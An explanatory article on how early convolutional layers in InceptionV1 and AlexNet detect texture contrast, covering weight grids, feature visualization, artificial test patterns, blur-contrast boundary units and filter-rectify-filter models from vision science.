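# How early convolutional layers detect texture contrast, and whether their weights keep spatial structure

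## What is texture contrast, and what would it mean for weights to keep spatial structure?

Texture contrast is a difference in texture between two adjoining regions of an image. In a photograph of a hummingbird in sharp focus, for example, tiny feathers fill the bird's head with fine detail, while the background beside it is a smooth blur. Image-recognition networks contain units that respond where such regions meet. A unit is a learned feature detector that the network applies at every position of the image, producing a single number at each. A texture-contrast unit's output is high along the outline of the hummingbird's head, where feathers meet blur. An ideal unit of this kind gives zero in the middle of either region. It may also have a fixed polarity, so that it responds to feathers on the left and blur on the right but not to the reverse.

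The central examples are the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in the online journal Distill, examined the weights (numbers learned in training) that feed these detectors. It concluded that the network places texture detectors with no preferred side on opposite sides of a patch, rather than passing on a contrast that earlier units have already found. One earlier unit, conv2d2 181, complicates this conclusion because it seems to respond to texture contrast itself.

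*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claims that people can read meaningful algorithms from a network's weights. Texture contrast detection is a fair test of this claim because two different algorithms could produce units that behave much alike. The claim passes if people can tell from the weights which algorithm the network runs, and if editing the weights changes the output as predicted.

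### Texture and spatial frequency

*Textures vs Non-Textures* proposes that an image region is a texture if global statistics describe its appearance well. People see gravel or fabric as texture, but not a single stone or a house. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* defines texture more loosely, as distinctive local features spread over an extended area. On either definition, texture is a property of a region rather than a single pixel, so a texture detector has to combine evidence over an area, and a texture-contrast detector has to compare two areas.

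The boundary between a fine black-and-white check and a plain grey surface is obvious even when both have the same average brightness. According to *Segmenting surface boundaries using luminance cues*, research on texture boundaries has mostly held brightness constant to isolate the other statistics. Natural boundaries usually have differences in colour and brightness as well. Average brightness can also differ because one surface has more dark specks than the other, without any sharp step where they meet. A strong response along the hummingbird's outline therefore doesn't prove that a unit detects texture contrast, because an ordinary edge detector might respond there too.

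Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern repeats across an image. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and stripes that repeat every 40 pixels have a frequency of 0.025. Fourier analysis extends the idea to any image by treating the image as a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies and orientations. Blur weakens fine waves much more than coarse ones, so an out-of-focus background has mostly low spatial frequencies. A pattern's frequency doesn't depend on its strength, so the weave of a fine cloth has a high frequency even when it is faint.

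Texture covers more than fineness. Vertical and horizontal stripes with the same spacing are equally fine but are different textures. High-low frequency detectors respond to one kind of texture contrast, a change in fineness from one side to the other.

### What a convolutional unit computes

A convolutional layer takes a stack of maps, one for each input channel, and produces a new stack with one map for each of its units. A colour photograph has three input channels: red, green and blue. In deeper layers, the input channels are the units of the previous layer.

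Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* derives the formula for such a layer. With the nonlinearity added, the response of unit $o$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$
h_o(i,j)=\max\left(0,\; u_o+\sum_c\sum_{a=-\Delta}^{\Delta}\sum_{b=-\Delta}^{\Delta}K_{o,c}(a,b)\,x_c(i+a,\,j+b)\right).
$$

$x_c$ is the map of input channel $c$, and $a$ and $b$ are offsets down and to the right from the current position. $K_{o,c}(a,b)$ is the weight for that channel at that offset. The bias $u_o$ is a constant that raises or lowers the total. The maximum with zero is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative total with zero. A 3×3 convolution has $\Delta=1$, and a 1×1 convolution has $\Delta=0$.

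Fix the unit and one input channel, and what remains of the weights is a small two-dimensional array. This is the weight grid, the object that Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, display when they study how one unit feeds another. A positive entry means that activity of the input channel at that position raises the unit's response, and a negative entry means that it lowers the response. A 3×3 weight grid might look like this:

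| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Above** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Level** | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Below** | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The numbers are illustrative, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes a 1-2-1 pattern in the columns of the real weights, similar to the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector.

Suppose the input channel gives 1 wherever the image has fine texture and 0 wherever it is smooth, and the bias is −1. With fine texture in the left column only, the total is 1 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the unit responds. With fine texture in the right column only, the total is −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. With fine texture everywhere, the positive and negative weights cancel, leaving only the bias of −1, which the ReLU also turns into 0. The grid therefore detects texture contrast with a definite polarity, even though its input channel has no preferred side.

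If all nine entries are +1 instead, texture in the left column gives 3 − 1 = 2, and so does texture in the right column. The unit still measures how much texture is present, but its output no longer depends on which side the texture is on.

Mathematical convolution flips the grid of weights along both axes before multiplying. As Dive into Deep Learning explains, neural-network software omits the flip, so the weight on the left multiplies the input on the left. A reader who assumed the mathematical convention would read every polarity backwards.

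A real unit adds up the results from many such grids. Each unit in conv2d2, InceptionV1's third convolutional layer, has 64, one per input channel. The grids show where each channel counts for or against a response, but not what the channel detects. Voss and colleagues therefore compare interpreting weights to reverse engineering a compiled program, where an analyst must learn what each stored value represents before the instructions make sense.

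### Invariance and equivariance

The same weights apply at every position, and this fixes how a layer behaves when a pattern moves. Let $T_v$ be the operation that shifts an image by an offset $v$. Dive into Deep Learning defines the two possible behaviours of a function $f$ as

$$
f(T_vX)=T_vf(X)\quad\text{(equivariance)},\qquad f(T_vX)=f(X)\quad\text{(invariance)}.
$$

When the bird moves, an equivariant response map shifts by the same amount, while an invariant output stays the same and so contains no information about the bird's location.

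Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, shows that a layer is translation equivariant if and only if it shares its weights across positions. A layer's stride is the step between neighbouring positions at which it computes its output. A stride above 1 skips positions, which weakens the equivariance. By the fourth of the layers described below, neighbouring positions are 8 image pixels apart, so equivariance is exact only for shifts by multiples of 8 pixels, and only away from the image borders.

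Rotation is different, because an ordinary convolutional layer has no built-in rule for it. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning compares two ways to add one for quarter turns. One is to require a single grid of weights to look the same after each quarter turn. In a 3×3 grid, all four corners must then be equal, and so must the four cells between them, which leaves three free weights. When such a grid acts on a plain image, a quarter turn of the image about the unit's position doesn't change the response. The unit is therefore invariant to quarter turns and can't tell a vertical edge from a horizontal one.

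The alternative is to keep an unrestricted grid and use four rotated copies of it, each as a separate unit. These units form an equivariant family, meaning that turning the image by 90 degrees turns the response maps and moves each response from one unit to the next. For the example grid above, this gives one unit for texture on each of the four sides, and the half-turned copy has reversed polarity.

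Networks develop such families during training without being designed to. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes rotated copies of curve detectors, line detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. The symmetry is approximate, and some families lack a member.

In a deeper layer, the inputs are channels from the previous layer rather than pixels. If an input channel responds equally to all orientations, rotating its weight grid is enough to produce the rotated unit. If the input channel prefers one orientation, the rotated unit also needs a different input channel that prefers the rotated orientation. A researcher therefore needs to know how the input channels behave under rotation to interpret a rotating pattern of weights.

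### The early layers of InceptionV1

A unit at a given position depends on a limited part of the photograph, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of this region for a chain of $L$ layers with kernel sizes $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

$$
r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i.
$$

The kernel size is the width of the weight grid. Pooling layers count too. Max pooling keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood, and in this part of InceptionV1 it also halves the resolution. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list.

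| Layer | Kernel sizes | Units | Output positions | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7, stride 2 | 64 | 112×112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1, after 3×3 max pooling | 64 | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 in parallel, after 3×3 max pooling | 256 | 28×28 | 43 for the 3×3 branch, 59 for the 5×5 branch |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 in parallel | 480 | 28×28 | up to 91 |

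The units of conv2d0 act directly on colour pixels. Most are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which are small striped templates that respond to an edge or grating in one orientation. Conv2d1 combines these units, and some of its own units are complex Gabor detectors. These add up Gabor filters that are negatives of one another, so they respond to an edge in roughly one orientation whichever side is darker.

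Conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution, so each of its weight grids is a single number with no spatial arrangement. It can mix channels that respond at the same place, but it can't weight one channel on the left and another on the right.

Conv2d2 uses 3×3 grids again, and its units include detectors of lines, tiny curves and various textures. A handful, including conv2d2 181, respond to different textures on different sides. The next layer, mixed3a, contains the high-low frequency detectors. Mixed3b follows it and contains object boundary detectors, which combine changes in spatial frequency with edges and colour differences.

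In the 3×3 branch of mixed3a, a 1×1 convolution called a bottleneck first reduces conv2d2's 192 channels to 96, and the 3×3 convolution acts on those. The network therefore stores no direct weights between a conv2d2 unit and a high-low frequency detector. Researchers multiply the two sets of weights together to get expanded weights, which give one 3×3 grid per conv2d2 unit. These only approximate what the network does, because the multiplication ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions.

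The cells of that grid also overlap in the pixels they cover. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, and each depends on a patch 27 pixels wide once pooling is included. If the whole receptive field covers pixels 1 to 43, the left column depends on pixels 1 to 27 and the right column on pixels 17 to 43, an overlap of 11 pixels. A single conv2d2 response covers 19 pixels, which is wide enough to contain a texture boundary. The network could represent a left-right difference within one cell, between cells, or both.

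### What "spatial structure" can mean

"Spatial structure" can refer to a pattern in the weights that enter a unit. The example grid has such a pattern, with positive numbers on the left and negative numbers on the right. A grid with nine equal entries has none, and neither does any grid in conv2d1. Looking at the weights is enough to check for this kind of structure.

The phrase can also refer to a layout in the unit's own receptive field, where the response depends on what appears where in the image patch. A unit can have such a layout without a spatial pattern in its immediate weights. For example, complex Gabor detectors in conv2d1 have weight grids that are single numbers, but they respond to edges in a preferred orientation because the arrangement comes from the 7×7 grids of conv2d0. To establish a layout, researchers have to find which images drive the unit and test how its response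 changes when they move or rotate parts of those images.

It is disputed whether the next layer uses that layout. At each position, conv2d2 181 outputs a single number that doesn't indicate which side of its patch had the finer texture. Evidence that mixed3a uses the unit's layout would have to come from how its weights place those numbers relative to the boundary that a high-low frequency detector prefers. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that conv2d2 181 appears to have a spatial layout, but interprets its outgoing weights as those of a plain detector of high spatial frequency.

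## Which units respond to texture contrast, and how do we know?

Conv2d2 181 belongs to a small group of conv2d2 units that respond to different textures on different sides. Most other texture units in the layer respond to a single kind of texture, such as a hatch pattern or a fine grain. Researchers sorted the units in InceptionV1's early layers into such groups using the images that excite each unit and the weights connected to it, and they spent only a few minutes on many units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports how the next layer's units respond to controlled images, but has no such measurements for individual conv2d2 units. The description of the conv2d2 group is therefore provisional. It is also broad, since two textures can differ in colour or orientation as well as fineness.

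The evidence is much better for mixed3a, where the same article identifies fifteen high-low frequency detectors among 256 units, or about 6%. The tests used images built by an optimizer, photographs and artificial patterns.

### Images built to excite a unit

Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen unit's response. The resulting image is causal evidence, because each change to the noise was made to strengthen that response. Photographs alone can't provide this evidence, because the unit could be responding to the differences in colour and brightness that usually accompany fine texture.

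A single optimized image may show only one of the things that excite a unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article about the method, gives the example of a unit in mixed4a, a deeper layer of InceptionV1. One optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimized several images at once and pushed them to differ, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that excited the unit supported the second reading, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

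The push comes from a diversity term, which the optimizer maximizes together with the unit's response. *Feature Visualization* builds this term from a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions. Let $A_i(x,y)$ be the response of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$, and let $m$ and $n$ number the images in the batch. Then

$$
G_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}A_i(x,y)\,A_j(x,y),\qquad
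C=-\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G^{(m)})\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G^{(n)})}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G^{(m)})\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G^{(n)})\rVert}.
$$

Here "vec" flattens a matrix into one list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional, so a high value of $C$ means the images in the batch have different mixtures of features.

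*High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows such a batch for the unit mixed3a 136. The images varied, but they all had a high-frequency pattern on one side and a low-frequency pattern on the other. If the unit also responded strongly to something unrelated, such as a small circle, signs of it would probably have appeared in the batch. This can happen in InceptionV1, where one deeper unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

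Two details make the images slightly harder to interpret. Other patterns form along the boundary between the two sides, which the article attributes to parts of the image that probably have little effect on the unit. The high-frequency side also contains only greens and magentas. Some of the detectors' inputs respond weakly to those colours, so the detectors may have a slight colour preference.

The diversity term is a better check on the kind of texture than on its position. The Gram matrix sums over all positions and discards location, so two images with the same textures in different places count as nearly identical. *Feature Visualization* notes that the term can take other forms, but one based on the Gram matrix does little to push the optimizer toward a different layout. Evidence that each detector has a fixed polarity therefore has to come mainly from other sources.

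### Photographs that excite a unit

The article also reports a search of ImageNet, the labelled photographs InceptionV1 was trained on, for the images that gave the highest response in each detector. For mixed3a 136, it shows the part of each image where the response peaked. These photographs are a check on whether people have misread the optimized images, which don't look like real photographs.

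Many of the photographs show a finely textured object in focus against a blurred background. Examples include the hummingbird's head, the lattice of a microphone, and the small rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others have no blurred region at the boundary. In one, the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, and in another the fine detail comes from the text of a watermark. The low-frequency side can therefore come from either camera blur or a smooth surface.

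These examples also show why the units shouldn't be called object-boundary detectors. The metal and the screen belong to the same object, and a watermark printed over a picture isn't an object in the scene. A high-low frequency detector can respond in both places because the frequency changes there. Where two objects with equally sharp and equally fine surfaces meet, the frequency doesn't change, so a pure frequency-contrast detector should give little or no response. The article doesn't report a test of this.

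Finding the inputs that produce a unit's strongest responses doesn't show which inputs produce weaker ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also examined photographs that produced moderate responses in InceptionV1's curve detectors, and found mostly imperfect curves or curves at slightly wrong angles. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* presents only the strongest examples, so another kind of input that produced moderate responses could have gone unnoticed.

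### Artificial patterns

Artificial patterns make it possible to test the detectors without any objects in the image. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* generated images in which a fine pattern meets a coarse one, rotated the whole arrangement through 360 degrees, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. It then plotted every detector's response to every combination of orientation and frequency ratio. Neuroscientists call a plot of response against one of these variables a tuning curve.

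Each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered the full circle. The full circle matters here. Let $\theta$ be the direction that points from the smooth side to the fine side, and let $\theta_0$ be the direction a unit prefers. An idealized detector with a fixed polarity, and one without, would respond as follows:

$$
r_{\text{polar}}(\theta)=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\theta-\theta_0)\bigr),\qquad
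r_{\text{non-polar}}(\theta)=\bigl|\cos(\theta-\theta_0)\bigr|.
$$

The first curve has one peak, while the other has two, 180 degrees apart, because a half turn swaps the two sides but leaves the boundary at the same angle. The curve for an ordinary line detector, or for an edge detector that ignores which side is darker, has two peaks for the same reason. High-low frequency detectors respond most strongly to a single range of orientations, so they distinguish a boundary with finer texture on the left from one with finer texture on the right.

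Rotating the image also rotates the waves that make up each texture, so a unit that responds most to waves in one direction might appear to respond most to a boundary at one angle. The design of the patterns makes this unlikely. The article's related single-texture test images combine cosine waves at right angles to each other, which produces a crossed pattern that looks the same after a quarter turn. If the two-sided images used the same texture, a unit that responded only to wave direction would respond equally at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the detectors don't.

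The article's experiments varied the frequency ratio because nobody knew in advance how large the difference between the two sides had to be to produce a response, and because a second variable shows whether the orientation result is robust. The article doesn't state a minimum ratio. At a ratio of 1 the two sides are the same, so an ideal contrast detector would not respond.

Differences in brightness are hard to eliminate. A cosine wave has the same average brightness at any frequency, but only over whole cycles. A wave that repeats every 80 pixels doesn't complete a cycle within a detector's 43-pixel receptive field, so the low-frequency side may act as a light or dark patch. Shifting the waves while keeping the boundary in place would show whether this affects the response, but the article describes only the two variables above.

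*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence for what a unit detects and claims that all seven could be applied to high-low frequency detectors with some adjustment. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports five of them: the three tests above, the wiring into the detectors and their use by later units. It leaves out two tests. One is to rotate photographs and track the response from one detector to the next, which *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* recommends for checking that units are rotated copies of each other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* rotates artificial patterns instead. The other is to set the weights by hand and see whether the hand-built version behaves like the original.

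*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) provides some independent evidence about where in a network this information is available. It used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activity whether an image contains a given concept. Probes for high-low frequency contrast were most accurate at intermediate layers and comparatively poor at the earliest and latest ones. Probes for snakes kept improving with depth, perhaps because the snake images came from categories the network had learned to classify. The contrast result is consistent with a feature that the network computes partway through and then uses for something else. But a probe can combine the activity of several units, so the result doesn't show that any single unit detects the contrast.

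### Blur-contrast boundary units in AlexNet

Entezari and Bair reported similar units in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (2019), a little over a year before *High-Low Frequency Detectors* appeared. Their study, a preprint without peer review, examined AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Most of the detail below comes from the second convolutional layer, Conv2, which has 256 units.

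Entezari and Bair set out to study blur rather than boundaries. Oleskiw and colleagues had found that some neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual cortex, responded more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. It was unclear what these neurons would prefer in natural scenes, because researchers can show an awake monkey only a limited number of images while recording from a neuron. A network doesn't have this limit, so Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet the same kind of shapes, picked out the units that preferred blur, and then searched millions of natural image patches to see what those units responded to.

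They began with 51 simple shapes, bright on a dark background, and drew each at up to eight rotations, leaving out rotations that looked identical. They blurred each of the resulting 362 shapes with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped averaging filter, at standard deviations of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, which gave 2,534 images. For Conv2 they used shapes 31 pixels across, small enough to fit within the units' receptive fields of at most 51 pixels. They mainly analysed each unit's value before the ReLU, so a response could be negative.

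Let $r(s,b)$ be a unit's response to shape $s$ at blur level $b$, let $m(b)$ be the mean over all 362 shapes, and let $b^*$ be the blur level of the unit's single highest response. To pass either of their criteria, a unit had to have its highest response at an intermediate level, so that $0<b^*<32$. The other conditions were

$$
\text{lax: } m(b^*)>m(0)\ \text{and}\ m(b^*)>m(32),
$$

$$
\text{strict: } m(b^*)>\max_s r(s,0)\ \text{and}\ m(b^*)>\max_s r(s,32).
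$$

Under the strict criterion, a unit's average response across shapes at the best blur level must exceed its response to any shape that is perfectly sharp or extremely blurred. The heaviest blur, 32 pixels, is excluded because the shapes lose their distinctive features there and all responses are close to zero. If every sharper shape suppresses a unit, its highest response falls at that level by default. Entezari and Bair give the example of a unit that prefers a boundary between greenish and reddish regions, which no grey shape contains.

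In Conv2, 62% of the units responded most strongly with no blur, 10% at the heaviest blur and 28% at levels in between. Only 28 units, or 11%, met the lax criterion, and seven of those met the strict one.

To find out what these units respond to in photographs, Entezari and Bair ran 50,000 images through the network. Conv2 computes each unit at 27×27 positions, so every unit responded to about 36.45 million patches. They kept the ten patches with the highest responses and the ten with the lowest. They also traced each response back through the weights to produce an image of the details that contributed to it.

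Five of the seven strict units preferred blur across the whole receptive field. Another preferred a gradual change of shading, as on a rounded surface. The last, unit 041, preferred a boundary between a blurred region and a sharp one. Entezari and Bair called this type a blur-contrast boundary unit. The table compares some of their examples.

| Conv2 unit | What its preferred patches contain | Criterion met |
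|---|---|---|
| 118 | Blur everywhere | Strict |
| 077 | A gradual change of shading | Strict |
| 041 | Blur or a blank area at lower left, fine texture at upper right | Strict |
| 027 | Fine texture at lower left, blur at upper right | Lax |
| 115 | A sharp target at lower left, a blurred background at upper right | Neither |
| 203 | A small red target at lower left, a plain whitish area at upper right | Neither |

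The patches that suppressed unit 041 most strongly had the opposite layout, with texture at the lower left and blur at the upper right. This is evidence that the unit does more than respond to texture at the upper right, since such a unit would not be expected to be most suppressed by the reverse layout. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* doesn't provide this evidence for its units. Brightness may also contribute, since the preferred patches tended to go from light to dark and the suppressive patches from dark to light.

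#### Why blurring the whole image misses these units

The last two units in the table respond more strongly when one side is blurred and the other is detailed. They fail a test for blur selectivity because the test blurs the whole shape, which increases the response on the first side and decreases it on the other.

A simple model shows how serious this is. Suppose a unit's response is $F-S$, where $F$ is the amount of fine detail on the side that should be sharp and $S$ is the amount on the side that should be smooth. Suppose also that blur multiplies the fine detail on both sides by the same factor $q(b)$, which is 1 with no blur and falls towards 0 as blur increases. The response becomes

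$$
r(s,b)=q(b)\,\bigl(F_s-S_s\bigr).
$$

If at least one shape has more detail on the correct side, the unit responds most strongly with no blur. Then $b^*=0$ and the unit fails both criteria, so a perfectly balanced blur-contrast boundary unit could never pass. Entezari and Bair found that blur generally reduced the responses of units 115 and 203, as the model predicts.

The model also suggests that the units that passed aren't the purest examples. They must have some imbalance, such as stronger suppression by detail on one side than excitation by detail on the other, or a separate response to shading. Unit 041's possible preference for a brightness gradient would be an imbalance of this kind.

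#### How many there are

Because the blur test was bound to miss such units, Entezari and Bair inspected the preferred and suppressive patches of all 256 Conv2 units by eye. They looked for units in which the two sides had opposite effects and so did the two levels of blur. They judged 36 units (14%) to be primarily blur-contrast boundary units and another 16 (6%) to be secondarily so. They named only five such units among the 28 that passed the lax criterion.

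These counts are estimates, based on judgements that Entezari and Bair describe as subjective. They give no numerical threshold for including a unit or for separating primary from secondary cases, and leave a quantitative criterion to future work. Unit 203, for example, could reasonably be classified as a colour-contrast unit, because its preferred patches have a red target on one side and a whitish area on the other, which differ in colour and brightness as well as detail. In blank regions, it is also hard to tell a plain wall from an out-of-focus background, because both lack fine detail.

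Testing the units with artificial images that are blurred on one side and sharp on the other would settle many of these cases. Entezari and Bair acknowledge that their shapes are poorly suited to this and call for an image set that includes such boundaries. Their shapes also excited the units only weakly. Even in the half of Conv2 that is less sensitive to colour, the strongest response to a shape averaged only a little over a third of the strongest response to a natural patch.

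The 14% in AlexNet and the 6% in InceptionV1 therefore can't be compared directly. The AlexNet count includes units whose two sides may differ in ways other than spatial frequency, while the fifteen InceptionV1 units passed a test with controlled patterns. The AlexNet study also found that details at many orientations contributed to the responses of the blur-contrast boundary units, which suggests that these units respond to how fine the texture is rather than to stripes in one direction.

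Similar units occur deeper in AlexNet. With the small shapes, 11% of units in Conv3 and 9% in Conv4 met the strict criterion, and a substantial fraction of those in Conv3 were blur-contrast boundary units. One unit in Conv5 preferred a blurred region surrounded by sharp forms, and sharp objects surrounded by blur suppressed it. A later unit could get this preference by combining boundary units that face different directions, but Entezari and Bair didn't trace the weights to check.

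### How later units use the contrast

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* traced the weights from its detectors into mixed3b, the next layer of InceptionV1. Their most important role there seems to be supporting units that detect boundaries. This fits the suggestion in *Zoom In* that the detectors are one of several rough cues for the edge of an object, especially when the background is out of focus.

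A boundary detector has little need to distinguish polarity, because it should respond to an object's edge whether the object is on the left or the right. Accordingly, Mixed3b 345, which detects vertical boundaries, has strong positive weights from both fine-left and fine-right high-low frequency detectors, arranged along a vertical line. The other boundary detectors that the article examined also have similar weights for the two polarities.

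The ReLU makes this way of discarding polarity work. Let $d$ be the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right. An ideal pair of opposite detectors gives $\max(0,d)$ and $\max(0,-d)$, and a unit that adds them with equal weights gets

$$
\max(0,d)+\max(0,-d)=|d|.
$$

The sum depends on the size of the contrast but not on its direction. Without the ReLU, the two outputs would be $d$ and $-d$, which cancel. Mixed3b 345 also receives input from detectors of edges, colour contrasts and line ends, so it can respond to a boundary where the texture is equally fine on both sides.

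A unit that responds to a shape can also have negative weights from high-low frequency detectors at places where the shape should continue unbroken. A change of frequency there suggests that the object has ended, and lowers the unit's response. For example, Mixed3b 314, which detects double boundaries, has positive weights where a boundary at a particular angle should appear and negative weights where the object should be continuous.

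To see how typical boundary detection is, the article ranked the 480 units of mixed3b by the strength of their connections to all the high-low frequency detectors. It measured strength with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which counts positive and negative weights alike. Eight of the top twenty units take part in some form of boundary detection. The article doesn't state what share of all mixed3b units do so, so we can't calculate how far eight out of twenty exceeds chance. The ranking also measures the size of the weights, not their effect on the output. Switching off the fifteen detectors and measuring how much the boundary units' responses fall would test that effect directly.

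The detectors also contribute to units for bumps and notches, shapes like lines and curves, and at least one texture. One of these units, mixed3b 276, responds to one texture in the centre of its receptive field and another around it, and relies heavily on other texture units. From mixed4a onwards, the network uses the boundary information to detect more complex object shapes.

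## How can stacked filters detect a change of texture, and which steps need position in the weights?

Detecting a change of texture is harder than detecting an ordinary edge. At an ordinary edge, most of the light pixels lie on one side and most of the dark pixels on the other. In a fine texture such as woven cloth, light and dark pixels alternate, and moving the cloth by the width of one thread swaps them. A high-low frequency detector should respond to cloth on its high-frequency side wherever the threads fall.

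Vision scientists have studied the same problem in people and animals. They call a boundary first-order if the two sides differ in brightness or colour, and second-order if they differ only in a property such as contrast, orientation or fineness. Their models divide the computation into steps, so we can check whether each step needs weights that vary with position.

### Why linear filters fail

A linear filter multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and sums the results. Graham (2011), in *Beyond multiple pattern analyzers modeled as linear filters*, explains why a coarse linear filter misses broad stripes made of fine texture. Each region of the filter receives about as much light as dark, so the two cancel and the output stays near zero wherever the filter lies. A filter small enough to respond to the fine detail doesn't help on its own, because its outputs follow the local pattern but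 don't indicate how that pattern is arranged on a larger scale.

Adding a second linear filter doesn't help either. Take a row of eight pixels, where 1 is light, −1 is dark and 0 is mid-grey:

$$
x=(1,-1,1,-1,0,0,0,0).
$$

There is texture on the left and plain grey on the right. The first filter subtracts from each pixel its neighbour to the right, so $d_i=x_i-x_{i+1}$ and

$$
d=(2,-2,2,-1,0,0,0).
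$$

The second filter adds the first three of these numbers and subtracts the last three, which gives 2. If the pattern shifts by one pixel within the left half, so that it starts with a dark pixel, every sign flips and the output becomes −2, although the texture is still on the left.

Writing the two filters as one shows what went wrong:

$$
(d_1+d_2+d_3)-(d_5+d_6+d_7)=x_1-x_4-x_5+x_8.
$$

Most of the pixels no longer affect the output. The output is also 2 when the texture is on the right and starts with a dark pixel, so the output's sign doesn't indicate which side the texture is on.

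No choice of weights lets a stack of linear filters respond positively to both a texture and the same texture with light and dark swapped. Any such stack $L$ satisfies $L(-x)=-L(x)$, so swapping light and dark flips the sign of its output.

### Filter, rectify, filter

The usual solution in vision science is the filter-rectify-filter model. A fine linear filter acts first, then a rectifier makes its output non-negative at each point separately, and a coarser linear filter compares the results across space. The rectifier can replace negative values with zero, as a ReLU does, take absolute values, or apply a smooth function such as squaring. According to Graham, many researchers seem to have arrived at such models independently, and an early suggestion dates from 1975.

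In the example, taking absolute values turns $d$ into (2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the second filter outputs 6. Shifting the pattern by one pixel no longer changes the output. With the texture on the right, the output is −6, which a final ReLU would turn into 0. The table compares this with the linear version and with a plain sum of the rectified values.

| Input | Linear: left minus right | Rectified: left minus right | Rectified: total |
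|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texture on the left | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Texture on the left, signs flipped | −2 | 6 | 7 |
| Texture on the right | −2 | −6 | 7 |
| Texture on the right, signs flipped | 2 | −6 | 7 |
| Texture everywhere | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The total uses the same weight at every position, so it gives 7 whichever side the texture is on.

Rectification has to come between the two filters. If we take the absolute value only at the end, all four one-sided inputs give 2.

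The first filter is also necessary, because it distinguishes fine texture from coarse. Without it, rectifying the pixels would give 1 for every light or dark pixel and 0 for grey. This would distinguish cloth from a grey wall, but not a fine pattern from a coarse one such as (1, 1, −1, −1). Taking differences between neighbours separates the two, because many neighbours in the coarse pattern are equal. With fine texture on the left and this coarse pattern on the right, the full model gives 4, or 2 if the coarse pattern starts one pixel later in its cycle, so the response varies but keeps the correct sign. Adding inputs that prefer coarse patterns, with the opposite weights, can strengthen the response. The trained high-low frequency detectors have both kinds of input, known as the HF factor and the LF factor.

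The first filter can also have a preferred orientation or none. Graham compares the two using broad stripes that differ either in contrast or in the orientation of their fine detail. Both kinds of filter work when the stripes differ in contrast, but a filter with a round receptive field fails when they differ in orientation, because it responds equally to vertical and horizontal detail. A unit therefore needs oriented inputs to detect a herringbone boundary, but not to compare only fineness.

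### The same steps in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 can compute absolute values using ReLUs, although it has no dedicated layer for this. For example, mixed3b 345 does so by adding high-low frequency detectors of opposite polarity. In conv2d0, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so adding a pair's outputs after the ReLU also gives an absolute value.

For the texture on the left, the first filter in the pair produces (2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the second produces (0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The left-minus-right comparison gives 4 for the first and 2 for the second. A detector with only one of these inputs would respond with the correct sign, but the size of its response would vary as the texture moved. With both inputs, it gives 6 either way.

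The max pooling between conv2d0 and conv2d1 reduces the variation further. If we ignore the loss of resolution and suppose that pooling keeps the largest value among each position and its immediate neighbours, the first list becomes (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0) and the second becomes (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0). The comparison now gives 6 and 5, so either input alone would be nearly enough. Pooling has no learned weights and treats every position in its window alike.

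Conv2d1 then merges the pairs into complex Gabor units, which also tolerate small changes in an edge's position. The layer is a 1×1 convolution, so this merging needs no position in the weights. In models of human vision that Graham describes, a second stage similarly collects the rectified responses of filters that share a centre but prefer different frequencies or orientations.

In practice, many of the colour and Gabor filters in conv2d0 are imperfect, possibly because little of the training signal reached the first layer. The complex Gabor units are also only approximately invariant to position and polarity, so some of the light-dark pattern may reach later layers.

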